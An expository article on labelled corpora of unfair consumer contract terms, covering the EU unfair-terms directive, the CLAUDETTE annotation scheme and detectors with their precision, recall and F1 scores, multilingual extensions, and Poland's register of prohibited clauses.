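# Machine-readable corpora of unfair contract terms and enforcement decisions

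## Unfair terms, labelled data and the problem of telling errors from preferences

A corpus of unfair contract terms is a machine-readable collection of clauses from consumer contracts, each labelled with a judgment on whether it treats the consumer fairly. Lawyers and computer scientists build such corpora mainly to train programs that search contracts for clauses the law forbids. One entry comes from the terms of service of Academia.edu, a website where researchers share papers. It gives the company the right to close the site or end the contract at its sole discretion, "at any time and without prior notice". *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the clause and labels it clearly unfair.

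Everyone who opens an account accepts that clause, but accepting it doesn't clearly show what they want. Some users may have read it and not minded, because they could move their papers elsewhere in an afternoon. Others may have disliked it but signed up anyway because the company offered no version of the site without it. Many never read it. All of them leave the same record, a click. Wilhelmsson and Willett raise the legal version of this problem in *Unfair terms and standard form contracts*, where they ask whether contracts should count as balanced almost by definition because they rest on the will of the parties.

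European consumer law does not make that presumption for standard-form contracts, which the business alone drafts and the consumer can accept or refuse but not negotiate. According to *Unfair terms* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of its case law, this is because consumers have less bargaining power and knowledge than businesses, and so agree to terms they cannot influence.

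### The test in Article 3

The governing text is the European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), which member states had to turn into national law by the end of 1994. Article 3 applies to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. Such a term is unfair if it goes against good faith and creates a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and obligations, at the consumer's expense.

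If the business wrote a term in advance and the consumer could not influence its substance, the term always counts as not individually negotiated. A business that claims a standard term was individually negotiated has to prove it. Even if the parties negotiated one clause, the unfairness test still applies to the rest of the contract as long as the contract as a whole is a pre-written form.

In *Aziz*, a 2013 case about a Spanish mortgage, the Court of Justice of the European Union told national judges to assess imbalance by asking which national rules would apply if the contract were silent on the point, and how much worse off the contract leaves the consumer than those rules would. Because the baseline is each country's default law, the same clause can produce different results in two member states.

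A term can create a "significant" imbalance under Article 3 even if it does not cost the consumer much. In *Constructora Principado* (2014), a developer's contract made a home buyer pay a municipal tax and the cost of connecting the water and drains, both of which Spanish law placed on the seller. The developer argued that one term could not prove an imbalance unless the court weighed the whole contract, and the Spanish appeal court asked whether the burden had to be large in relation to the price. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it did not. A sufficiently serious impairment of the consumer's legal position is enough, such as an extra obligation that national law does not impose, although the judge must still take the other terms into account. Article 3 covers only imbalances that disadvantage the consumer, not those that disadvantage the business.

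Good faith is the part of the unfairness test most closely tied to what the consumer wants. According to the preamble to the directive, a business can meet this requirement by dealing fairly and equitably with the other party, whose legitimate interests it has to take into account. Under *Aziz*, the judge asks whether the business, dealing fairly, could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. The judge has to imagine those negotiations because they did not take place.

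Article 4 prevents courts from assessing the fairness of a contract's main subject matter or the adequacy of its price, as long as the wording is plain and intelligible. Someone who pays three times the going rate for a telephone has probably made a mistake from which a business has profited, but the overpayment is not an unfair term under the directive. Member states may go further than the directive, and can extend the unfairness test to price in some cases. Under Article 6, an unfair term does not bind the consumer, and the rest of the contract stands if it can survive without that term.

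### Grey lists and blacklists

The Annex to the directive describes seventeen kinds of term that may be unfair. It is a grey list, so a term on it still needs an assessment. The list is also not exhaustive, so a term not on it can be unfair too. Many entries contain a word that requires judgment, such as "disproportionately" or "unreasonably".

The Academia.edu clause, for example, fits point (g) well, which covers terms that let a business end a contract of indeterminate duration without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds. Point (f) covers terms that let a business dissolve the contract at its discretion when the consumer has no such right. Whether the clause fits point (f) depends on the rest of the document, because it does not fit if users can close their accounts whenever they like. Even if the clause fitted a point perfectly, the judge would still have to apply Article 3,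 considering the nature of the service and all the circumstances in which the parties made the contract.

A blacklist leaves out that last step, since the terms on it are always forbidden. The German Civil Code has one list of each kind. Section 309 contains prohibitions "without the possibility of evaluation", and section 308 contains those with it. Under section 309, for example, a standard term that shifts the burden of proof to the other party's disadvantage is void. The European Annex also mentions burdens of proof, but there such a term only *may* be unfair. Section 308 covers, among other things, terms that let the business release itself from its duty to perform without an objectively justified reason stated in the contract. Applying that rule requires deciding what counts as an objective justification.

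Both lists are older than the directive. iuscomp's *Standard Contract Terms Act*, an English version of the 1976 statute whose rules moved into the Civil Code in 2002, includes an outright prohibition on clauses that raise the price of goods or services due within four months. A general clause, now in section 307, supplements the lists by voiding any standard term that unreasonably disadvantages the other party contrary to good faith. An outline of the review from the University of Potsdam takes the rules that need least judgment first, starting with section 309, then section 308, then transparency and the general clause.

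The difference between blacklisted and grey-listed terms matters when turning law into data. Someone who knows the rule can often spot a blacklisted term from its wording, but for a grey-listed term the wording is only part of the evidence, and two careful lawyers can disagree about it without either misreading anything.

### How courts produce texts with verdicts

Individual control, one of the two ways unfair terms are reviewed, takes place within a single consumer's dispute. The judge examines the term in that consumer's contract and the circumstances in which it was signed. If the necessary facts and law are before the court, the judge must raise the question of unfairness even if the consumer has not.

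Most consumers never take their disputes to court, as Lippi and colleagues point out, and individual control can do little about a clause that nobody litigates. Abstract control addresses this. Article 7 obliges member states to let consumer organisations or other bodies with a legitimate interest challenge standard terms before a court or an authority on behalf of everyone who might sign them. No particular consumer has to appear, and the business need not have used the term in a contract yet.

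Hungary's consumer authority sued Invitel, a fixed-line telephone operator, over a term that let it bill subscribers retroactively for paying by money order without specifying how it would calculate the fee. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Pressemitteilung Nr. 51/12* (2012), a member state may provide that a term annulled in such an action no longer binds any consumer who has a contract with that business on the same standard conditions. Abstract control can also extend beyond a single business. *Mortgage loans* (2024), another of the Court's press releases, concerns "floor" clauses, which stop a variable mortgage rate from falling below a set level. In that case, the Court accepted a single collective action against a whole country's banking system, using the average consumer as the point of reference.

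Abstract and individual review both end with a piece of contract wording and an official decision on whether it is unfair, which is most of what a data point needs. An abstract decision is about wording in general use, so it still applies fairly well when someone copies the wording into a database, but an individual decision may depend on facts that the wording does not contain.

In an individual dispute, the judge must read an ambiguous clause in the way most favourable to the consumer, but Article 5 excludes that rule from abstract proceedings. The same clause could therefore pass in an individual dispute and fail in abstract proceedings. In an individual action, the consumer can also decline the protection and keep a term they know is unfair. In its digest entry on the 2016 case *Sales Sinués*, the Court of Justice of the European Union includes this choice among the rights that a consumer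 would lose if a collective action simply absorbed the individual one.

### From verdicts to a classifier

A labelled corpus is a set of units cut from contracts, usually sentences or clauses, each with a label such as "potentially unfair" or "acceptable". The label may come from a court, a regulator or a lawyer the researchers consulted. Units labelled potentially unfair are positive examples and the rest are negative. The corpus is then a list of $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ represents the text of unit $i$ and $y_i$ is its label.

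A classifier is a program that predicts $y$ from $x$. The simplest useful kind lists the words and word pairs in a sentence, gives each one a numerical weight, and flags the sentence if the sum of the weights passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the program's output matches the labels in the corpus as closely as possible. The researchers then test the program on contracts left out of training, because it can do very well on examples it has already seen by memorising them.

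Suppose training has produced these (invented) weights: 1.0 for "sole discretion", 0.8 for "any time", 0.4 for "reserves the" and −0.9 for "with notice", with a threshold of 1.5. The Academia.edu clause contains the three phrases with positive weights and scores 2.2, so the classifier flags it. It does not flag "The company reserves the right to close accounts at any time, with notice to the user", which scores 0.3. The positive phrases are realistic, since Lippi and colleagues found all three among the word pairs that best separated potentially unfair sentences from the others in one of their classifiers. But the classifier can miss a paraphrase. "We may withdraw the service whenever we choose" gives the business much the same power and scores zero. More elaborate models cope better with paraphrase, but they also learn from the pairing of text and label. Their training does not require comparing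 a clause with the default rule of national law or with the terms a fair negotiation might produce.

Three numbers describe how well a classifier performs. In a set of 100 clauses, for example, 10 might be unfair, a prevalence of 10%. The classifier might flag 12 clauses, 8 of which are unfair.

| | Unfair | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
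| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged clauses that are truly unfair, here $8/12 \approx 0.67$. Recall is the share of unfair clauses that the classifier flags, here $8/10 = 0.80$. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

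F1 is hard to inflate because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A program that flags every clause has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.10 and its F1 only 0.18. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is much easier to inflate. The classifier in the table labels 94 out of 100 clauses correctly, while a program that never flags anything labels 90 correctly.

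Precision also depends on prevalence, which people tend to forget when they apply a score from one set of contracts to another. Suppose the same classifier runs on 1,000 clauses, of which only 20 are unfair, and makes errors at the same rates as before. It catches 16 of the 20 but also flags about 44 of the 980 acceptable clauses. Precision drops to about 0.27, so nearly three in four flags are false alarms, even though the classifier has not become any worse.

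### Why choices do not separate errors from preferences

Some AI researchers want programs to infer what people value from what they do, and the click on the Academia.edu terms shows why this is hard. The person who clicked may have been content with the clause and chosen sensibly, or may have badly wanted a month's notice and chosen carelessly. Both accounts predict the same click. Watching the person for longer does not help, because any pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that favouring the simplest combination does not pick out the right one either. The program needs a normative assumption about what counts as a value or an error, which behaviour alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann also observe that people often agree when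 they judge one another irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The corpora are a possible source of these assumptions, because courts and consumer authorities have spent decades writing down judgments about bad bargains, each tied to a particular text and often to a named business that stood to gain. A program could use findings of unfairness to learn which acceptances do not reflect preferences if each finding marked an exploited error, that is, a choice against the person's own preferences from which the other party to the contract gains. But a judge who applies Article 3 does not have to find that anyone made a mistake, and the good-faith test concerns whether a consumer would have agreed to the term in a hypothetical negotiation.

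## CLAUDETTE: online terms of service marked up by lawyers

The lawyers who graded the Academia.edu clause clearly unfair worked for CLAUDETTE, a research project at the European University Institute in Florence whose name is a contraction of "clause detector". Before a consumer organisation can challenge standard terms in court, someone has to choose the contracts, search them for suspicious clauses, assess those clauses legally and draft the case. Lippi and colleagues wanted to automate the search, so that a senior lawyer would have to read only the flagged sentences. For that purpose, a label only has to mean that a lawyer should look at the clause, which is a much weaker claim than that the clause is unfair.

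The corpus contains the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Amazon, Dropbox, Facebook, Netflix and Uber. Lippi and colleagues chose large, established services and used the latest terms available to European customers. The annotators judged that 1,032 of the 12,011 sentences (8.6%) contained a potentially or clearly unfair clause. The share ranges from 3.3% in Microsoft's terms to 16.2% in those of TrueCaller, a caller-identification app.

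### The annotation rules and their authority

Each tag consists of one of eight categories and a grade: 1 for clearly fair, 2 for potentially unfair, 3 for clearly unfair. Five of the categories come from earlier work by the legal scholars Loos and Luzak. The project added arbitration, content removal and "contract by using", where simply visiting a site counts as acceptance.

| Category | Clauses | Contracts | When the annotators gave grade 3 | Authority cited for the rule |
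|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | 296 | 49 | No liability for physical injury, intentional harm or gross negligence | Annex to the directive |
| Unilateral termination | 236 | 48 | At any time, for any or no reason, or without notice | None |
| Unilateral change | 188 | 49 | Never; always grade 2 | Examples in the Annex, no judgment |
| Content removal | 118 | 45 | At full discretion, or without notice | None |
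| Contract by using | 117 | 48 | Never; always grade 2 | None |
| Choice of law | 70 | 47 | Never; grade 2 unless the consumer's home law applies | None |
| Jurisdiction | 68 | 40 | Disputes go to courts away from the consumer's home | *Océano* judgment |
| Arbitration | 44 | 28 | Abroad, or at the arbitrator's discretion instead of by law | None |

The counts add up to more than 1,032 because one sentence can fall under several categories. For example, a sentence in the licence of Rovio, a Finnish games company, lets Rovio choose between the customer's local courts and arbitration in Helsinki. The annotators graded the sentence clearly fair on jurisdiction and clearly unfair on arbitration.

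The labels for jurisdiction clauses have the firmest legal basis. In *Océano* (2000), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a clause that sent consumers to the seller's home courts. The annotators applied that ruling directly, marking a clause clearly fair if it sends disputes to the consumer's local courts and clearly unfair if it sends them to distant ones, with no grade in between.

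Following the directive's Annex, the annotators gave the top grade to clauses that exclude liability for death or personal injury. They gave grade 2 to clauses that exclude broad classes of loss, such as any harm from malware or an interruption of the service, and to clauses with a blanket phrase like "to the fullest extent permissible by law". They gave grade 1 to clauses that specify which liabilities the company cannot escape, such as the one for the game World of Warcraft.

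Every unilateral change clause received a 2, even a mild one in which Twitter wrote that its services "may change from time to time". Lippi and colleagues explain that the Court had not yet ruled on such clauses, although the Annex has several examples pointing towards unfairness. The Court had considered a related issue in *Invitel*, a Hungarian case about retroactive telephone charges, but not an online service's power to rewrite its terms. Contract by using clauses also all received a 2, because "a good argument can be offered" against them.

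Under the rule on termination, a clause that states grounds for closing an account got a 2, and one that lets the company close it at any time or without notice got a 3. Unlike the other rules, this one has no judgment cited for either half by Lippi and colleagues, so the "clearly" in the Academia.edu label expresses the annotators' confidence in their own legal argument. The argument is respectable, and some entries in the Annex support it, but the same grade on a jurisdiction clause rests on a court judgment, and the data format doesn't distinguish the two.

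Lippi and colleagues write that only a competent institution can establish with certainty that a clause is unfair, and that a clause they marked may turn out to be fair if someone litigates it. They add that a mutual right to end the contract might be harmless on one service but unfair on another, where the user would lose purchased apps or an email address.

### How far the annotators agreed

Three annotators wrote the guidelines together and revised the markup several times, making some corrections after studying the errors of early detectors. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it can also bias the labels towards what such classifiers can find.

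Because these annotators had conferred throughout, Lippi and colleagues measured agreement on fresh material. Two annotators who had studied the final guidelines independently marked ten more contracts, including those of Ryanair, Slack and Zalando. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.871. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

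Here $p_o$ is the share of sentences on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each labelled at random at their usual rate. Correcting for chance matters a lot when most sentences are harmless. If each annotator marks 11% of sentences as unfair, chance agreement is $0.11^2 + 0.89^2 \approx 0.80$, so a kappa of 0.871 corresponds to agreement on about 97% of sentences.

This high figure shows that the guidelines are clear enough for two trained people to apply in the same way, but not that the guidelines are right in law. Two people who follow a rule that every change clause gets a 2 will agree on those clauses, whatever a court would decide.

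### Two sentences from Dropbox

Dropbox's terms require any judicial proceeding to take place in the courts of San Francisco County, California, and the annotators graded that sentence clearly unfair. They graded the next sentence clearly fair because it provides that if the user lives in a country whose laws let consumers sue in their local courts, such as an EU member state, "this paragraph doesn't affect those requirements".

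Each grade is correct for its sentence, but a user in Bologna has accepted both sentences, and together they preserve the right to sue there. The supposedly unfair clause therefore hardly affects the people the directive protects. A user who reads about San Francisco and doesn't know Italian procedural law might still give up on a claim. That could justify the grade as an objection to the contract's clarity, but the *Océano* rule is about where the lawsuit takes place.

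Lippi and colleagues discarded more information when they trained the detectors, treating grades 2 and 3 as one positive class and everything else as negative. The San Francisco sentence becomes a positive example, while the exemption falls into the same negative class as thousands of sentences that have no bearing on fairness. A detector therefore cannot learn that one sentence can remedy the unfairness of another. Lippi and colleagues give this case, a jurisdiction clause followed by an exception, as a reason for future work on context.

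A detector trained on grades 2 and 3 as a single class learns mostly from clauses that the lawyers thought arguable, because grade 3 is rare. *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages* (Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues, 2024), which uses a later version of the corpus, lists 1,508 tags at these two grades in its English contracts. Only 256 of them, about one in six, are at grade 3. For liability, the largest category, it is 8 out of 498.

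Dropbox's termination clause lets it close an account, with notice, if the user breaks the terms, puts others at risk, or has no paid account and hasn't logged in for twelve months. Many people would agree to that if asked. The clause is labelled 2 and Academia.edu's is labelled 3, but once the two labels are merged, both count as positive.

### From sentences to a vote

Before training, Lippi and colleagues dropped fragments of fewer than five words. This left 9,414 sentences, 11.0% of them positive. Most of their detectors begin with a bag of words, a list of the words in a sentence that ignores their order. Each word $j$ gets a number, usually

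$$x_j = \text{tf}_j \times \log\frac{N}{n_j}$$

where $\text{tf}_j$ is how often the word occurs in the sentence, $N$ is the number of sentences and $n_j$ is the number of sentences containing the word. The logarithm is near zero for a word like "the" and large for a rare one. Pairs of adjacent words get numbers in the same way, which recovers a little of the word order, and so do grammatical tags such as "noun" and "verb".

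A support vector machine then learns one weight per feature and flags a sentence if $w \cdot x + b$ is positive. This is the weighted checklist from the introduction with a particular method for choosing the weights. With $y_i = 1$ for a positive sentence and $-1$ for a negative one, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)\bigr)$$

The sum adds a penalty for every training sentence that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, so that the machine's output doesn't depend heavily on a word that appears only twice in the training data. The constant $C$ sets the balance between the two.

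A single support vector machine has to use the same weights for all eight categories, even though jurisdiction clauses and content removal clauses share little vocabulary. So Lippi and colleagues also trained eight machines, one per category, and flagged a sentence if any of the eight did.

Unfair clauses often run over several sentences. A sequence model makes use of this by labelling all the sentences of a contract together. It scores each sentence on its own, then adds a score for how well its label fits the labels of the sentences before it. This doesn't solve the Dropbox problem, because the model still has to reproduce the "positive" label for the San Francisco sentence.

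Lippi and colleagues also tried a tree kernel, which compares the grammatical structure of sentences, and two kinds of neural network that process the words in order. Their final detector is an ensemble of five of the others (both versions of the support vector machine, both sequence models and the tree kernel). It flags a sentence if at least three of them do.

They trained each detector on 49 of the 50 contracts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every contract. This is a fairer test than leaving out random sentences, because sentences from the same contract resemble one another.

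| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.828 | 0.798 | 0.806 |
| Eight support vector machines | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| Eight sequence models | 0.848 | 0.720 | 0.772 |
| One support vector machine | 0.729 | 0.830 | 0.769 |
| One sequence model | 0.759 | 0.778 | 0.758 |
| Tree kernel | 0.777 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
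| Recurrent neural network (LSTM) | 0.696 | 0.723 | 0.698 |
| Flag every sentence | 0.123 | 1.000 | 0.217 |

These figures come from the preprint. Those in the journal version differ slightly, including 0.805 for the ensemble and 0.781 for the eight support vector machines. All are averages over contracts, so an F1 in the table isn't exactly the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it.

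An average contract in the test has 188 sentences, about 21 of them positive. At its measured rates, the ensemble would flag about 20 sentences, three or four of them wrongly, and miss about four positive ones. That is useful for a lawyer who would otherwise read the whole document. The neural networks probably did worse because a few thousand sentences are too few to train them from scratch, as Lippi and colleagues suggest.

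The ensemble did less well on the ten additional contracts, with a precision of 0.782, a recall of 0.708 and an F1 of 0.736. Ten contracts are a small sample, and some of the companies, such as an airline and a fashion retailer, differ from most of the original 50. But these were the only contracts whose labels nobody had revised after seeing the detector's errors, so the lower score is probably the better guide to performance on new documents.

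### What "sole discretion" suggests about the learning

Lippi and colleagues examined the single support vector machine's support vectors to see what it relied on. These are the training sentences closest to the boundary, and they determine its position. Lippi and colleagues then ranked word pairs by how much more often they appeared in the positive support vectors. "Sole discretion" and the other two positive phrases from the introduction's example ranked near the top. So did "we may", "terminate your" and "liable for", along with generic pairs such as "these terms" and "the services".

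Most of these are phrases that companies use to reserve a power or disclaim a duty. The phrases work well partly because the annotation rules are nearly rules about wording. If a termination clause is clearly unfair when it applies "at any time" and "without notice", then a classifier that can spot those phrases has learned most of the rule. Grammar helped less than vocabulary, judging by the tree kernel's lower score.

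The detectors' errors show where a clause's wording is a poor guide to whether it is unfair. Galassi and colleagues trained similar detectors in German, Italian and Polish, and found that they repeatedly flagged clauses allowing *users* to delete their own content at any time. These clauses use the same words as unfair ones, but they give the power to the consumer, which the directive allows. The English system wrongly flagged a clause from CrowdTangle, a social media analytics tool, that disclaimed losses resulting from the customer's own failure to meet an obligation. About 14% of all false positives concerned responsibility for damages in this way. The system also missed a sentence letting Skype transfer its rights and obligations to any third party without prior notice.

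Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues (2022), in *AI in Search of Unfairness in Consumer Contracts*, describe the trained system as having generated "its own concept of unfairness". On this evidence, that concept would more accurately be described as one-sided drafting. One-sided drafting and unfairness overlap enough to produce an F1 around 0.8, but an imbalance under Article 3 depends entirely on who holds a power and who bears a loss, which a bag of words represents only by accident.

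### Written reasons for each label

A label alone doesn't show a consumer or a program what is wrong with a clause. In *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks* (2021), Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues tried to add the reasons. They doubled the corpus to 100 contracts, with 21,063 sentences, of which 2,346 (11.1%) are potentially or clearly unfair. Four legal experts collected and analysed the documents over eighteen months. For five of the eight categories, the team wrote lists of rationales, short English sentences that each give one reason a clause is unfair, and linked every unfair clause to the rationales that applied. The lists range from 7 rationales for unilateral change to 28 for termination. The team left out the other three categories because the unfair clauses in each almost always had the same rationale.

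The Academia.edu termination clause has two rationales: it states no grounds for termination, and it allows termination without notice. A liability clause from Box, a file-storage company, has seven, covering losses including lost data, lost reputation and losses the company had been warned about. These rationales give much more information than a grade. However, they concern the allocation of rights and risks, and none records whether the user understood the clause or would have refused it.

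Ruggeri and colleagues built the rationales into a memory network, a neural network with a store of texts that it can draw on while classifying. The network turns the clause into a vector $q$ and each rationale into a vector $m_i$, computes a similarity $s(q, m_i)$, and converts it into a weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$. It then adds up the weighted rationales,

$$c = \sum_i \sigma\bigl(s(q, m_i)\bigr)\, m_i$$

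attaches $c$ to $q$, and classifies the combined vector. Many memory networks use a softmax, which forces the weights to add up to one, so that some rationale always has to count. With the sigmoid, all the weights can be close to zero, as they should be for a fair clause, or several can be high at once. The rationales with high weights then serve as the explanation.

In the version with weak supervision, the network had to work out for itself which rationales go with which clauses. With strong supervision, training added a penalty whenever a correct rationale $m_+$ failed to beat an incorrect one $m_-$ by a margin of 0.5:

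$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.5 - \sigma(s(q, m_+)) + \sigma(s(q, m_-))\bigr)$$

Suppose the network gives "no notice" a weight of 0.4 and "dormant account" a weight of 0.3 for the Academia.edu clause. The penalty is then 0.4. If training then moves the weights to 0.8 and 0.1, the penalty falls to zero.

The table compares the strongly supervised network with a support vector machine. It also compares the network's top-ranked rationale with a simple baseline that always picks the most common rationale in the category.

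| Category | F1, support vector machine | F1, memory network | Unfair clauses for which the network used any rationale | Top rationale correct, where used | Commonest rationale correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 0.350 | 0.526 | 55% | 74% | 70% |
| Unilateral change | 0.673 | 0.665 | 87% | 85% | 84% |
| Content removal | 0.538 | 0.606 | 15% | 38% | 55% |
| Limitation of liability | 0.636 | 0.659 | 17% | 32% | 68% |
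| Unilateral termination | 0.636 | 0.666 | 100% | 39% | 39% |

The F1 scores are lower than those of the original detectors because each category is now tested separately, with far fewer positive examples. Arbitration had the fewest (106 clauses in 43 contracts) and gained the most, which makes sense because a written description of what to look for helps more when examples are scarce. The older method still did slightly better on unilateral change.

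The results are much weaker as explanations than Ruggeri and colleagues' summary suggests. They stress that the correct rationale was usually among the network's top three, which was true in nearly nine out of ten cases for arbitration and unilateral change. But for termination, the category with the most varied reasons, the network's first choice was no better than always giving the same rationale. For liability and content removal, it seldom used a rationale at all, and when it did, its first choice was right less often than always giving the same one would have been. The corpus contains the lawyers' reasons, but the network mostly did not learn to match them to clauses. Ruggeri and colleagues report no agreement figure for the rationales, so it's hard to know how often a second team of lawyers would have assigned the same ones.

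### The same contracts in four languages

An English corpus is of limited use to consumer authorities that work in other languages. For *A Corpus for Multilingual Analysis of Online Terms of Service* (2021), Drazewski, Galassi and colleagues had lawyers who were native speakers mark up the English, German, Italian and Polish versions of 25 contracts. They added a ninth category for clauses that treat use of the service as consent to the privacy policy, and these clauses are always graded 2.

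The labels sometimes differ between language versions of the same terms because the texts themselves differ. In English, Yelp reserves the right to discontinue its site "without notice or liability", and the sentence is tagged for change, termination and liability. The Polish version doesn't mention liability, so it has no liability tag. In English, anyone who uses Evernote is deemed to have accepted its terms. The Italian version only requires users to accept the terms when they register, which is unobjectionable, so the annotators left it unmarked. Some differences look deliberate. The German version of Spotify's terms, for example, doesn't bundle the privacy policy into the agreement as the English one does, and it omits the English arbitration clause.

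So two users of the same service may have accepted terms with different labels. Some contracts also make one language version prevail, as Mozilla's does with the English. A translation with milder terms may then not describe the terms the company would rely on in a dispute.

Galassi and colleagues extended the collection to 50 contracts in each language, 200 documents in all, and asked whether lawyers really need to annotate every language afresh. They compared four routes, using the same plain support vector machine for each:

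- train on contracts that lawyers annotated in the target language;
- transfer the English labels to the matching sentences of the target-language version, then train on those;
- translate the English contracts by machine, keep their labels, and train on the translations;
- keep the English detector and translate each new contract into English before testing it.

Transferring labels requires aligning the two versions, since their sentences don't correspond one to one. The method represents each sentence as a vector, then pairs sentences to maximize overall similarity while keeping both documents in order.

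| Route | German F1 | Italian F1 | Polish F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers annotate the target language | 0.638 | 0.621 | 0.630 |
| Transfer of labels | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.619 |
| Translated training contracts | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| New contracts translated into English (Google Translate) | 0.677 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

The cheapest approach did best in all three languages, although with Google Translate its advantage over new annotation was statistically significant only for German. It depends on good translation. With Joshua, an older system, the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.54. Transferring labels lowered scores by only one or two points.

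This helps consumer authorities, which can borrow the English detector. The result needs more care as legal evidence, because a system scores well by reproducing the project's own reading of European law, and the German, Italian and Polish lawyers all applied the same guidelines. The corpus doesn't label differences between German and Polish default rules, although these can change whether a clause is judged unfair. The agreement figure Galassi and colleagues cite is the original kappa of 0.871, which comes from English contracts.

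### Other markets, and a second life as a benchmark

Most of the early contracts came from well-known platforms, so it was unclear whether a detector trained on social networks and games would work on, say, a financial service. To examine this, Jablonowska, Lagioia and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Cross-Market Generalization Capability of the CLAUDETTE System*, enlarged the English corpus to 142 contracts. They trained the detector on three of four market sectors and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each sector had served as the test. The task was again binary, with grades 2 and 3 merged.

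This is a harder test than leaving out single contracts, because companies in one market tend to disclaim the same things. Lagioia and colleagues sorted the 100-contract corpus into nine sectors and counted the practices in each. Every contract for productivity and business software excluded liability for lost data, compared with about 7% of those for travel and accommodation services. Exclusions for any kind of loss appeared in all the productivity contracts and in 28.5% of the travel ones. A detector trained only on travel contracts will have had few examples of the lost-data exclusion, the clause that matters most to someone storing files. The annotators considered two kinds of liability practice clearly unfair, exclusions for gross negligence and for injury or intentional harm, and these made up just over 1% of the 1,595 instances of questionable liability practices.

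Other researchers have since used the data. LEXTREME, a multilingual collection of legal tests for language models, includes the 25-contract corpus in four languages, as Galassi and colleagues note. The original 50 English contracts are part of LexGLUE, a benchmark for legal language understanding, under the name UNFAIR-ToS. The model is given a single sentence and has to name which of the eight categories of unfairness apply, if any. The test covers the type of clause but not its grade, so Dropbox's account closures after twelve idle months and Academia.edu's closures at will have the same correct answer, "unilateral termination". Work on language models, such as *Text to Trust* (2025), still uses the CLAUDETTE data.

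## Poland's register of prohibited clauses and the detectors built from it

Poland has thousands of clauses on which a court has ruled, whereas a CLAUDETTE label records what a few lawyers think of a clause. Under an act of March 2000, the Court of Competition and Consumer Protection, a specialised court in Warsaw, reviewed standard terms in the abstract. Once a ruling against a term was final, the term went into a public register kept by UOKiK, the Office of Competition and Consumer Protection. According to UOKiK's online guide *Abusive clauses*, businesses could not use the term in consumer contracts from then on.

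The court applied Poland's version of the Article 3 test, under which a term fails if it sets the consumer's rights and duties in a way that is contrary to good customs and grossly violates the consumer's interests.

### What an entry contains

The register has 7,786 entries, according to *Petycja w sprawie przedłużenia funkcjonowania rejestru postanowień wzorców umowy uznanych za niedozwolone* (Ziętek, 2025), a petition to keep the register open. About 450 come from banking, 240 from other financial services and 150 from insurance, together roughly one entry in nine. The rest come from markets such as property, education, telecommunications and energy, so the register covers a much wider range of everyday contracts than CLAUDETTE, which covers websites and apps.

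Each entry in the register contains the text of the clause, a number and a date. It also identifies the court, judgment, claimant, defendant, industry and type of problem, and users can search by any of these. The defendant's name is useful for studying exploited errors because it identifies a business that stood to gain from the clause, but no field describes the people who signed the contract.

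Bilski (2014) complained in *Rejestr klauzul niedozwolonych UOKiK wymaga pilnych zmian* that the register repeated the same clauses with small changes, and that businesses could not find out why the court had rejected them. UOKiK launched a new version in January 2019. beinsured.pl's *UOKiK updated the illegal clauses register* (2019) reported that it had a better search function, clause groups that matched the Civil Code, and the court's reasons for selected clauses. Ziętek (2025) wrote that very many entries included reasons.

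Many of the register's 7,786 entries are near copies of one another, which is a problem for anyone training a classifier. If a researcher splits the entries at random, many clauses in the test set will have a near copy in the training set, and the classifier can score well by memorizing it. Lippi and colleagues avoided a similar problem by testing their detector on whole contracts it had not seen. A researcher using the register could group the near copies and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set.

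A larger problem is that the register contains only prohibited clauses, since terms that survived a challenge were never added. A program trained on the register alone can learn what prohibited clauses look like, but it has no examples of what a business may lawfully write on the same subject. Developers have to find those examples elsewhere, and where they look matters a great deal.

### Whether an entry binds other businesses

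Under Article 479⁴³ of the Code of Civil Procedure, a final judgment against a term took effect for third parties once the term was in the register. *Extended legal effect of court rulings in unfair contract term cases* (2016) recounts how Polish scholars disagreed for years about whether those third parties included other businesses. Suppose the court condemned a clause in the contract of a gym in Kraków, and a gym in Gdańsk used the same clause. If the judgment applied to other businesses, the Gdańsk gym was breaking the law from the day the clause was entered in the register; otherwise, someone first had to win a case against that gym.

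In a resolution of November 2015, which Ziętek quotes at length, seven judges of the Polish Supreme Court set out the argument that the broad reading is efficient because it avoids a series of lawsuits over identical terms, all of which would have to end the same way. The broad reading also stops a business from escaping a ruling by copying the clause into its own contracts.

The objection is that the gym in Gdańsk never had a hearing. Fairness under the directive depends on the nature of the service and the other terms of the contract, and the Gdańsk gym's other terms may differ from the first gym's. It might, for instance, give members a right to cancel that makes the clause harmless, so a ruling on the first gym's contract doesn't settle whether the clause is unfair in Gdańsk.

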